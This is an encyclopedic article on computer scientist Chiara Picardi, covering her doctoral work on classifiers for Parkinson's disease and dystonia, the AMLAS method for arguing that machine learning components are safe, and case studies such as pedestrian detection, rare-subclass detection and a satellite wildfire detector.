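# Chiara Picardi and the safety assurance of machine learning

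## Who is Chiara Picardi, and how did she come to work on machine learning safety?

Chiara Picardi is a computer scientist who works on the safety assurance of machine learning. She is best known for co-writing AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for arguing that a machine learning component is safe enough to use, which the University of York published in 2021. She took her PhD at York in 2018, on programs that could help doctors diagnose movement disorders, and then joined a York research programme on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems. Papers from August 2025 on list her at Fujitsu Research of Europe, where she studies systems built from several language-model agents.

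### The terms of her field

A machine learning component is a part of a larger system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For example, engineers train the object detector in a self-driving car on many labelled pictures, using an algorithm that adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Richard Hawkins, later one of Picardi's regular co-authors, explains it in the University of York's *Richard Hawkins* as understanding what must happen before people can be confident that a driverless car or a drone will operate safely. This work usually produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use and setting.

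Suppose a manufacturer wants to let a car drive itself through a town at up to 30 miles an hour. Its safety case might claim that the car stops for anyone on a crossing. That claim depends on a narrower one, that the detector detects a person on the crossing early enough for the brakes to work. The evidence would include braking distances, the detector's score on pictures that weren't used to train it, and the number of those pictures that show darkness, rain or a wheelchair user. If every picture was taken on a dry afternoon, a reviewer can point out that even a high score doesn't show that the detector works in the dark or the rain.

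With ordinary software, the reviewer can also read the rules in the code. A trained detector may contain millions of numbers but no readable rule that defines a pedestrian, so the safety argument has to rely much more on the data, the training and the tests.

### A doctorate on movement disorders

Picardi began in medical research. In her thesis, *Characterization of neurological disorders using evolutionary algorithms*, Picardi (2018) asked whether search methods modelled on natural selection could help doctors diagnose and monitor Parkinson's disease and dystonia. She wrote it in York's Department of Electronic Engineering, supervised by Stephen L. Smith. The thesis is dated May 2018, and she deposited the examined version that November.

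Neither disease had an objective clinical test, and doctors often misdiagnosed both. Picardi cites earlier estimates that up to 25% of people diagnosed with Parkinson's have something else, and that the misdiagnosis rate for organic dystonia is between 25% and 52%. She wanted a cheap, non-invasive test in which sensors record the patient making a simple movement and a program called a classifier uses the recording to assign the patient to a group.

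An evolutionary algorithm finds such a classifier by starting with random candidates, scoring each one, keeping the best, making altered copies of them and repeating the process. Picardi used a variety called Cartesian genetic programming, which Julian Miller and Peter Thomson described in 2000. In this method, each candidate is a small network of arithmetic operations, encoded as a string of whole numbers.

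A toy case shows how the string turns into a formula. Take two inputs, a and b, numbered 0 and 1, and let the operation codes be 0 for add, 1 for subtract, 2 for multiply and 3 for divide. The string "2 0 1, 1 0 1, 0 2 0, 4" then describes three nodes and an output:

- Node 2 multiplies input 0 by input 1.
- Node 3 subtracts input 1 from input 0.
- Node 4 adds the result of node 2 to input 0.
- The last number makes node 4 the output.

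The string decodes to the formula (a × b) + a. Node 3 isn't connected to the output, so mutating it doesn't change the result, though a later mutation may connect it. In each generation, the algorithm usually keeps one parent, makes four mutated copies and selects the best of the five as the next parent. Because the string has a fixed length, the method avoids a common problem in genetic programming, where programs grow from one generation to the next without improving.

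Picardi chose the method mainly because people can read the formula it produces. The formula shows which measurements it uses, and it need not use them all. For comparison, she trained two standard kinds of classifier on the same data, a support vector machine and an artificial neural network. The contrast in readability is weaker with the support vector machine, because she used a linear kernel, which bases the decision on a weighted sum of the inputs that can also be written as a formula.

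### Reaching for a cylinder

The Parkinson's data came from Leeds, where the clinical researcher Jeremy Cosgrove and others assessed 58 patients and 29 healthy volunteers between February and October 2014. Standard cognitive tests showed that 22 of the patients had normal cognition, 23 had mild cognitive impairment and 10 had dementia. The other three were borderline, and Picardi included them in the full patient group but not in any of these subgroups.

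Each person sat at a table, reached for a cylinder 8 cm wide and 30 cm away, grasped it, lifted it and put it back. They did this five times with each hand under four conditions: at natural speed, in a darkened room when the cylinder lit up, as fast as possible, and from memory with their eyes closed. A sensor on the wrist tracked its position and rotation sixty times a second. Picardi computed 25 features from each reach, including movement time, reaction time, peak velocity, peak deceleration and a "jerk score" measuring how smooth the path was. A glove also recorded the fingers, but she left out its readings because they came in arbitrary units and didn't give the distance between thumb and index finger.

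She first ran the two standard classifiers on all four conditions. The eyes-closed condition separated the groups best overall, and she then evolved formulas for that condition alone. The setup had 25 inputs, 75 internal nodes, eleven mathematical functions and one output. A reach counted as positive if the output passed a threshold. Picardi tried 18 thresholds and summarised the results as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The figures below are means over ten runs on data held back from training.

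| Comparison (eyes closed) | Support vector machine | Neural network | Evolved formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients vs controls | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Normal cognition vs controls | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mild impairment vs controls | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Dementia vs controls | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Normal cognition vs mild impairment | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Normal cognition vs dementia | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
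| Mild impairment vs dementia | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The evolved formulas stay within three points of the best rival when patients are compared with healthy controls. They fall well behind when patients with normal cognition are compared with those with mild impairment, which is the comparison that would matter most for catching cognitive decline early. In an earlier paper, *Objective Assessment of Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease Using Evolutionary Algorithm*, Picardi, Cosgrove and colleagues (2017) reported that the evolved classifiers matched the other two methods in every case and beat them in some. In the thesis, the evolved classifiers come last in all seven comparisons. The conference paper includes 30 controls and the thesis 29, so the data changed at least slightly between the two.

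Picardi had picked the method because its readable formulas could show which features matter. The best single formula for telling dementia patients from controls scored 0.98 and used ten of the 25 features, and she prints it in full. But the best formulas from different splits of the data had no common set of inputs, so she concluded that she could not say which features matter for any of the comparisons.

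She names two limits. The patients were taking medication that eases their motor symptoms, so they may have moved better than they would have without it. And because there were so few people, she treated each person's ten reaches as separate samples. She defends this by saying that patients varied a good deal from one attempt to the next, but her description of the five-way split of the data does not mention keeping each person's reaches together. If one person's reaches were in both the training and test data, a classifier could score well partly by recognising the person.

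Two other things may have inflated the numbers. Picardi compared all four conditions and chose eyes-closed using the same data on which she reported her results. The dementia patients were also older than the controls, averaging 72.6 years against 63.8, and older people tend to move more slowly even without dementia. The 0.93 for dementia is probably too high for new patients, though measuring by how much would require a new sample.

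### Muscle signals in dystonia

The second experiment went badly, and Picardi writes about it frankly. Dystonia makes muscles contract involuntarily, twisting the body into repetitive movements or odd postures. Doctors distinguish an organic form from a functional one, in which the symptoms are just as real but have psychological causes. The two need different treatment but are hard to tell apart.

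A clinic in Melbourne recruited 30 patients with organic dystonia, 10 with functional dystonia and 30 healthy controls. The participants opened and closed their hands while electrodes on the skin recorded their muscles' electrical activity. Picardi kept the data from two forearm muscles, one that bends the fingers and one that straightens them, because the upper-arm muscles were hardly involved. Recording errors and missing consent forms reduced the data for the finger-bending muscle to 25 patients with organic dystonia, 7 with functional dystonia and 23 controls.

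She split each recording into single hand openings and applied a wavelet transform, which shows how much energy a signal has at each frequency and moment. She divided the result into 14 regions, two at 16 Hz, four at 32 Hz and eight at 64 Hz, and gave the classifiers the maximum, mean or standard deviation of each region.

None of the methods separated the groups well. The best score for organic dystonia against controls was 0.69. Comparisons with the small functional group gave inconsistent results. For organic against functional dystonia, the support vector machine scored 0.72, while the neural network scored 0.52 and the evolved formulas 0.55 on the same inputs. Picardi concluded that the groups showed no statistically significant difference, but she based this on the low scores and gave no significance test. Her conclusion is therefore better read as a failure to find a difference than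 as evidence that there is none.

To find out whether her method or her data was at fault, she retrained AlexNet, a neural network that others had trained on more than a million photographs, on the wavelet pictures themselves. It did no better, with a best accuracy of 64%, for organic dystonia against controls. On organic against functional dystonia, it reached 54% with the finger-bending muscle, where always answering "organic" would have been right about four times in five because organic samples outnumbered functional ones by 72 to 16.

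Picardi took this as a sign that the problem was in the recordings. That is plausible, but the network was given the same wavelet pictures, so its results could not reveal a fault in the step that made them. She did also try the older Fourier transform in place of wavelets, and the scores dropped to between 0.43 and 0.53.

She lists several things that may have gone wrong. Skin, body fat and neighbouring muscles all disturb surface electrodes. The person placing the electrodes lacked experience, and nobody could see the signal during recording. Some patients may have had dystonia that barely affected the forearm. She recommends repeating the experiment with more functional patients, with people whose dystonia affects the hand, and with equipment that shows the signal live.

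### The Assuring Autonomy International Programme

By the time the thesis reached the university's repository, Picardi had changed fields. In 2018 York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds work on engineering safety, set up the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *We are Assuring Autonomy* describes the programme's purpose as working out how we can be sure that a self-driving car, an assistive robot or a drone is safe and will act as expected. The programme turned its research into guidance for engineers, paid for demonstration projects with industry, and brought in outside fellows for fixed periods.

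Public figures for the funding differ. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a grant of £13.9 million for a project running from 2017 to 2028. Those dates seem to cover both the AAIP and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which succeeded it in 2024. The foundation also describes the centre as a £10 million partnership.

Picardi was there from the beginning as a Research Associate, a common first post after a doctorate in Britain. A slide deck from September 2018, four months after the date on her thesis, already lists her in the team. How she made the move is not documented in detail, but her first papers there suggest that the link was medicine, since she had spent her doctorate building diagnostic classifiers. Her entry in the bibliographic database CSAuthors lists two papers for 2019, both on the assurance of machine learning in medical diagnosis, and one of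 them deals with retinal disease. Work on pedestrian detection follows in 2020.

Four York colleagues appear again and again among her co-authors, and all four wrote AMLAS with her:

- **Richard Hawkins** is a Senior Research Fellow who came to research from industry. According to the University of York, he had worked as a software safety engineer at BAE Systems, the defence company, and as a safety adviser in the nuclear industry. He and Picardi also wrote a safety case for a satellite system that detects wildfires.
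- **Ibrahim Habli** was one of the programme's academic leads, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Dr Ibrahim Habli* records. He was her co-author on the retinal disease paper.
- **Colin Paterson** is a computer scientist. With Picardi he published a way to detect and deal with rare subclasses, kinds of input so scarce in the training data that a neural network handles them poorly.
- **Radu Calinescu**, whom the AI Standards Hub lists as Professor of Computer Science at York, was the third author of the paper on rare subclasses.

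Her current position is less clear, but her latest documented employer is Fujitsu Research of Europe, which her papers list as her affiliation from August 2025. The June 2025 preprint of the journal version of AMLAS still lists her at York. An undated University of York profile, *Collaborating across disciplines to improve the safety assurance of autonomous systems*, also describes her as a Research Associate in the AAIP. The profile starts with her doctorate and gives no earlier degree.

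The CSAuthors entry is the basis for treating the York researcher and the Fujitsu one as the same person, because it lists both sets of papers under *Chiara Picardi*. Searches found no biography or ORCID record (a researcher's registered identifier) that links the two posts or dates the move. Bibliographic databases sometimes merge people who share a name, but the similar subjects make the match likely here. A 2024 paper with York colleagues is about monitors that watch a machine learning component in use, and the August 2025 paper is about monitoring teams of agents in real time. The two affiliations do not show that she moved in the summer of 2025, because academic papers often give the address where the authors did the work. She may have left York some time before June.

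## How does AMLAS argue that a machine learning component is safe?

AMLAS splits the claim that a component is safe into smaller and smaller claims until a test result or a document can support each one. Engineers gather this evidence while they build the component and fit it into the method's argument templates.

### The notation

The templates use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to draw safety arguments. A "goal" in GSN is a claim, such as that a detector finds stop signs early enough for the car to stop. A "strategy" explains how a goal divides into smaller goals, and a "solution" is the evidence at the bottom, such as a test report. Other symbols mark assumptions, justifications and the context in which a goal holds. A small diamond under a goal means it still needs support, which makes gaps easier for a reviewer to spot than in a long written report.

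An argument pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks in curly brackets. The top goal in AMLAS is that "{ML component}" satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment. An engineer working on a car writes "the object detection component" in the blank and attaches the documents that describe the car and its roads. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), the journal paper on AMLAS, that reusing an argument saves work but can be dangerous in the wrong setting. The blanks mark what the engineer has to change when reusing the argument.

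### Three papers before AMLAS

The method grew out of a medical case. In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli (2019) constructed the argument that could be supported by the published results of a diagnostic system, which other researchers had built with data from Moorfields Eye Hospital. One neural network turned an eye scan into a map of the tissues, and another used the map to recommend how urgently the patient needed a referral.

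The main claim for the referral network was that it matched or beat human experts. Given only the scans, it matched the best two of eight experts and beat the other six. When the experts could also use clinical notes and photographs of the eye, it matched the best five and beat the other three.

Drawing the argument revealed gaps in it. Clinicians could inspect the tissue map but not the step from the map to the referral. Nobody had shown how useful clinicians found the map, so that goal remained marked as undeveloped. All the data came from one hospital's patients, and Picardi and Habli limited their claims to that setting. They also accepted that the argument did not directly address patient safety, since a system can match experts and still not be safe enough. They ended with a preliminary argument pattern that links a performance claim to its data sets, benchmark and clinical setting.

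The same year, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) presented a fuller pattern in *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis*. They called for "confidence arguments", which are reasons to trust the data, the model and anything else a performance claim depends on, but discussed them only briefly.

In 2020, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues changed the top-level claim of the safety argument in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. Previously, the claim was that the model reached a level of performance. Now it was that the model satisfied safety requirements, which engineers derive from the hazards of the whole system. They also gave the confidence arguments their own template and set out a five-stage process for producing the evidence. A separate assurance team would keep its own test data, and developers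 would log each change to the training and the reason for it. They largely left deployment for future research.

Picardi is the first author of all three papers. Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi, Yan Jia, Calinescu and Habli developed AMLAS together and published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The guidance added a scoping stage at the start and a pattern for every stage. Picardi is the third author of both the guidance and the 2025 journal paper.

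### The six stages

| Stage | What goes in | Evidence that comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets its safety requirements in that environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; the system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for the model; results of expert review or simulation | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the original ones |
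| 3. Data management | The measurable requirements | Data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; checks on them | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The measurable requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The way the team developed the model was adequate |
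| 5. Verification | The measurable requirements; the model; separate verification data | Test results; any mathematical proofs; a log that justifies the choice of checks | The model meets each measurable requirement |
| 6. Deployment | The model; the system and environment descriptions; the specification of the target hardware and software | A log of deployment assumptions; a check of the platform; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the system |

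The safety argument relies mainly on verification. If the model meets every measurable requirement, and those requirements capture the original ones, then the model is safe enough for its role. The deployment stage extends that conclusion to the finished system. The arguments about data and model learning support the main argument by giving a reviewer grounds for trusting the test results. For instance, if test pictures had leaked into the training data, even an excellent score would be poor evidence.

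### A road-sign detector, stage by stage

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that must obey traffic signs. A camera feeds pictures to a detector, which draws a box around each object and then labels it. A decision component uses the results to control the brakes, accelerator and steering. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reads a 30 mph sign as a 60 mph sign, the car may drive at twice the limit. The figures in the example are invented to show the reasoning.

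**Scoping** begins with the hazard. Engineers decide how many stop signs a car could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimate how many it will meet. They then work out how far away the car must see a sign to stop comfortably in bad conditions. In the example, this leads to three requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
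- It must report a stop sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers make sense only in the context of the whole car. At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera taking 30 frames a second would provide about 180 chances to detect the sign. At the same frame rate, a 1% false-alarm rate allows a false detection about every three seconds, so the decision component would have to wait for the same detection in several frames before braking. The first requirement also needs more precise wording, because if engineers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still score 95%.

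**The requirements stage** turns these into criteria that a model can be tested against. The usual score for an object detector is mean average precision, which combines how many objects it finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The fit is the area that the true and predicted boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels that share 80 pixels cover 120 in total, so they score 80/120, or 0.67. The example requires the detector to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs and to maintain it across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.

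The translation is the weakest step in the example. Paterson and colleagues ask engineers to show that a box that fails the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, but the safety argument needs the reverse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out will fail the score. An average can also hide a few very bad errors. Hawkins and colleagues warned in the 2021 guidance that relying too much on one measure can produce systems that pass their tests and still behave in unintended ways.

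The worked requirements cover only stop signs, and a similar average for speed limit signs would not reflect how dangerous each mistake is. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70. A better requirement would limit the dangerous confusions separately. In their 2020 paper, Picardi and colleagues had similarly suggested penalizing each error during training according to its effect on safety.

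In **data management**, the team checks whether the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example they come from Germany, so someone has to remove signs that don't apply on British roads. Trained staff draw the boxes, and others check a random sample. Completeness is harder, because the levels of weather, light, damage and obstruction give 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign. Some of these could never occur, but the team needs pictures of the rest. It finds too few pictures with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.

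To balance the data, the team merges some rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus pictures of speed limits. Some of the discarded pictures might have helped the detector tell 30 from 60.

The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune the model on the development data and check it on the internal test data. They do not see the verification data, and the people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the detector fail.

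In **model learning**, the developers start from YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and reuse a network from a self-driving truck to save training time. They train many candidates, and several meet the limits on both missed signs and false detections. The developers discard any candidate if another does better on both measures, then choose among the rest. They record their reasons in the log, including how they weighed missing a stop sign against braking needlessly.

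Under the guidance, if no candidate passes, the team returns to data management, the requirements or both. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that fails more often on pictures taken in bright sunlight, which the team might fix by collecting more such pictures.

In **verification**, people independent of the developers test the detector on hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They also use DeepCert, a tool that measures how much simulated fog a network can tolerate. In the example, the detector falls below its required score once the fog passes 0.5 on the tool's scale. If fog on the car's roads normally stays below that level, the result supports the claim that the detector is robust. The tool can also prove that no smaller amount of fog will cause a misclassification, but only for the pictures in the verification set.

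If fog on those roads often reaches 0.6, the claim fails, and the team may have to revise the robustness requirement, collect more foggy pictures, train again and repeat the verification. The verification data is then less secret, because the developers know which kind of picture caused the failure and can train for it. A fair second test therefore needs new pictures.

In the **deployment** stage, engineers test the detector in the car. The car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and may make the detector less accurate. The engineers therefore repeat the verification on that computer and check the results against the three original requirements. They also plan how to monitor the detector in use and what the car will do if the detector stops meeting its requirements.

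Problems found at this point can require returning to the beginning of the process. Paterson and colleagues report that this happened with a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, now in clinical use. Deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not listed, in which the system correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the tissue. The team had to return to the hazard analysis that provides input to the scoping stage.

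### What the method covers

AMLAS is mainly for supervised models trained offline, which learn from labelled examples and stop learning before anyone uses them. It covers only the machine learning component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so engineers need other standards for the rest of the system. The York team's companion method, SACE, covers whole systems.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, fits AMLAS less well because there is no fixed set of labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, including Hawkins but not Picardi, adapted AMLAS to it in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). The main change is in data management, where plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets.

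Imrie and colleagues use a simulated delivery vehicle as their example. It had to reach its goal before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, averaged about 16 steps in unsafe zones and stayed within the collision limit. It also passed 500 random trials run by the verification team. But in 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, its success rate was 57.6% and it averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. They therefore sent the work back to data management.

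The targeted trials served their purpose, but the earlier passes were weaker evidence than they seemed. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true success rate between about 57% and 63%. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but an average of 16 can include many missions that exceed it.

### How much confidence the argument can give

AMLAS requires engineers to justify, in words, why the test data are sufficient and why the results can be trusted. It has no formula for turning evidence into a level of confidence, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the engineers have succeeded. Paterson and colleagues list related open problems, including how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. They cite other researchers who assign probabilities to component failures, but object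 that this work does not link the safety argument to the steps of developing a model.

A team could also complete every stage and still produce a dangerous detector, because the top pattern assumes that the system's engineers have identified the right safety requirements. If none of them thought of the portable stop signs that roadworkers hold, the detector could pass every check without ever being trained or tested on one.

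The guidance partly addresses this by calling for evidence about the model as well as the process, with at least one verification activity for each requirement. It also directs engineers to feed newly discovered failures back into the hazard analysis. These steps make an oversight easier to correct if someone notices it.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate safety. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which showed how a safety case can turn into paperwork. They defend safety cases as a way to make people examine risks openly and continually. That is a sensible reason to use one, but it doesn't show that AMLAS prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" for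 AMLAS, mostly with supervised learning, and say that further case studies are under way.

### Large language models

The journal paper sets large language models aside in a footnote. They are difficult to fit into AMLAS from the scoping stage, because AMLAS needs a component with a defined job and a general-purpose model has no single job. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes further obstacles for traditional safety cases. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may be no agreed right answers to test against, and an outside supplier may change the model after the safety case is finished.

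Four of the six AMLAS authors, not including Picardi, have responded in a paper written with others, which gives AMLAS a smaller place in a larger argument. This BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") has four parts. One covers ethics and another covers the safety of the whole system. The third, based on AMLAS, covers models built for a specific purpose. The fourth covers general-purpose models and relies on evaluations, independent audits and attempts to make the model misbehave.

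Habli and colleagues argue that even a general-purpose model needs a safety case for the setting in which people use it. A language model that advises doctors poses different risks from one that explains a car's decisions. Their argument keeps the central idea of AMLAS, that safety depends on context, but the part on general-purpose models is much less developed, and they describe the argument templates available for it as preliminary. Feakins, Habli and Morgan build on the BIG argument in *What's Your Context* (2025), a paper for a 2026 symposium, and still find that these models can be too complex for established methods.

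### Who uses it

Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has supported guidance in healthcare, defence and the car industry. They cite a supplement to AMLAS on the English National Health Service's website, an introductory book on AI assurance from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and ISO PAS 8800, a draft international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The supplement is the clearest sign of adoption, since it exists to help people apply AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues do not explain how much the other two documents took from the method.

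The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* says that industries worldwide have used the method, but gives no count. It offers a prototype tool, dated May 2022, that guides engineers through the stages in Microsoft Visio and builds the safety case as they go. It also quotes Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect, which applied AMLAS to a simulated wildfire-monitoring satellite mission and has since used it for other space technology.

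The centre links to three published applications: the wildfire system, an emergency braking system to protect pedestrians, and the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, so it is outside the method's main scope. According to Paterson and colleagues, its scoping and requirements stages were a significant challenge because sepsis and its treatment are uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment before they could write requirements for the model.

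## What happened when the method was applied and tested?

Between 2019 and 2024, Picardi and her colleagues tested AMLAS, its predecessors and some supporting techniques on machine learning tasks involving pedestrians, wildfires, road signs and pictures of cats. They found serious gaps in data and several faults in models. All the studies used recorded images or simulators, so they provide little evidence about whether AMLAS makes systems safer in use.

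### Pedestrians at a crossing

In 2020, a year before AMLAS appeared, the York group worked with researchers at Bosch, the German engineering company, on a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, began with a rule for the whole car, that it must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They turned this into three requirements for the detector:

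- From 50 metres away, it must identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one video frame out of five.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.

The 50 metres is meant to be the distance the car needs to stop comfortably. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed a speed of 60 km/h and brakes that slow the car by 20 km/h each second on a damp road. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds and travel only 25 metres; 50 metres is how far it would go in that time without braking. The error is on the safe side, since it leaves a second and a half to react, but a safety case should state such a margin explicitly.

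They allowed one miss in five because the next component in the car ignores changes that last a single frame. Their wording is loose, though. The camera takes 30 frames a second, so the car covers those 50 metres in 90 frames. Unless the rule applies to every run of five frames, the detector could miss someone in 18 of those frames in a row, which is more than half a second.

The requirements for the training data followed from the detector's requirements. If the detector must work at 50 metres, the pictures have to include people that far away. If positions must be right to within 50 cm, each labelled box has to contain the whole person, because a detector could match a label that cuts off an arm and still exceed the 50 cm limit.

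Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. Their imaginary car was meant for British roads in daylight. JAAD had no British crossings, fog, running pedestrians, umbrellas or people with disabilities, and it lacked variety in skin colour. Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car filming them, which made the data unsuitable for a decision at 50 metres.

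A detector trained on JAAD did badly on small figures, which are usually the distant ones. Any detector misses fewer people if it is allowed more false alarms, so the usual measure averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm rates. That average was 47% for pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall with nothing in front of them, 20% for those 75 to 100 pixels tall, and 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall. It rose to 62% when something hid more than three-quarters of a small figure.

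None of these figures measures performance against the one-in-five rule, which concerns the same person over successive frames. Gauerhof and colleagues did not have the software to test that. They also had no pictures from worn or scratched cameras, so they could not check whether the detector worked with ageing equipment. The study covered only data and training, and left verification and deployment for later.

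### An emergency brake built outside York

The most complete independent trial came from Sweden two years later. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe building SMIRK, an emergency braking system to avoid hitting pedestrians, and writing the safety case for its detector during development. They believed they were the first outside the York team to use AMLAS comprehensively.

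SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its designers deliberately kept the range of conditions it has to handle very small. Its safety case was still large, because AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence. Borg and colleagues published these items along with the software so that anyone can inspect or reuse them.

They learned that simulated pictures are least convincing as negative examples, meaning pictures of things that are not pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects someone has modelled, while a real street may contain other things that could trigger the brakes. They also found the scoring of object detectors so unintuitive that the project team needed training in it. Finally, they found that the formula for choosing among candidate models includes a safety decision, because it sets how many needless stops the team will accept to avoid missing one pedestrian. Everyone on the project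 has to agree on that number before the team chooses a model.

Borg and colleagues concluded that they had enough evidence for the machine learning in SMIRK. Their conclusion applies to a simulated car in a narrow set of conditions and excludes deliberate attacks. Their work does show that engineers who had not helped write AMLAS could follow the method to the end, which the York team's own examples could not show.

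### Finding rare cases

Gaps like the missing umbrellas are easy to check for once someone has thought of them, but unanticipated gaps are harder to find. In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) looked for rare subclasses, which can go unnoticed in a class that otherwise has plenty of examples. They published the final paper in 2021. The pedestrian study cites the 2019 version under only Paterson's and Calinescu's names, so Picardi may have joined later.

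Their method scores how familiar a picture is to a neural network. It uses the network's second-to-last layer, where each neuron either fires or stays inactive for a given picture. The steps are as follows:

1. For each class, count how many training pictures make each neuron fire.
2. Show the network a new picture and note the class it chooses.
3. Add up that class's counts for the neurons that fired, and divide by the total of its counts for all the neurons.

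Suppose there are three neurons and their counts for "cat" are 900, 600 and 100, a total of 1,600. If the network calls a picture a cat and only the first two neurons fire, the picture scores 1,500/1,600, or 0.94. If only the third fires, the picture scores 100/1,600, or 0.06, and is unlike most of the cats in the training data.

Errors were more common among images with low scores. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network misread 0.9% of all test images but 11% of the 356 with unusually low scores. On pictures of cats and dogs, the error rate was 10.5% overall and 20.5% among 190 low-scoring images, although the paper later reports 33 errors in that group, which would be 17%.

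To find out what the unfamiliar pictures had in common, the researchers showed 20 volunteers, in nine groups, the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring examples of a class. Six groups noticed that the unfamiliar cats were pale. Eight noticed that the unfamiliar fours had a closed, triangular top, and a count confirmed that only 6% of the fours in the training data had one. The volunteers could not have found the pattern in the cats from the network's mistakes alone, because pale cats did not stand out in a random sample of misclassified cats.

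As a remedy, the researchers added 705 pictures of white and pale cats and trained the network again. Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.3%, and errors on the 4,989 test pictures fell from 526 to 484. Nearly all the gain was on dogs, while errors on cats fell only from 224 to 222. Among the 144 unfamiliar cats, the new network corrected nine of 19 errors and made two new ones. This is better evidence that the remedy helped with the pictures it was meant for, but the numbers are very small. The researchers also did not test the effect of adding 705 pictures of ordinary cats instead, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data or from chance differences between training runs.

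They also tested the score as a run-time check on 6,934 new pictures. It flagged 247 for human review, and the network had misclassified 42 of these, compared with about 26 in a random sample of that size. The flags are therefore informative, but the check found only roughly one in 17 of the network's errors, assuming it made about 730 on those pictures, in line with its usual error rate.

### A wildfire detector for small satellites

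The most complete York example is a detector for spotting wildfires from orbit. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, wrote its safety case with Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow. They took the detector through all six stages of AMLAS, but carried out the last one only in simulation.

The plan was for eight small satellites to watch Oregon for fires. NASA's existing fire service can take up to about 51 hours to report a new fire, mainly because its satellites pass over so rarely. More satellites would shorten the wait, but sending every picture to the ground is slow. With a detector on board, each satellite could send a short text alert first, and sending 30 alerts would take about an eighth of a second.

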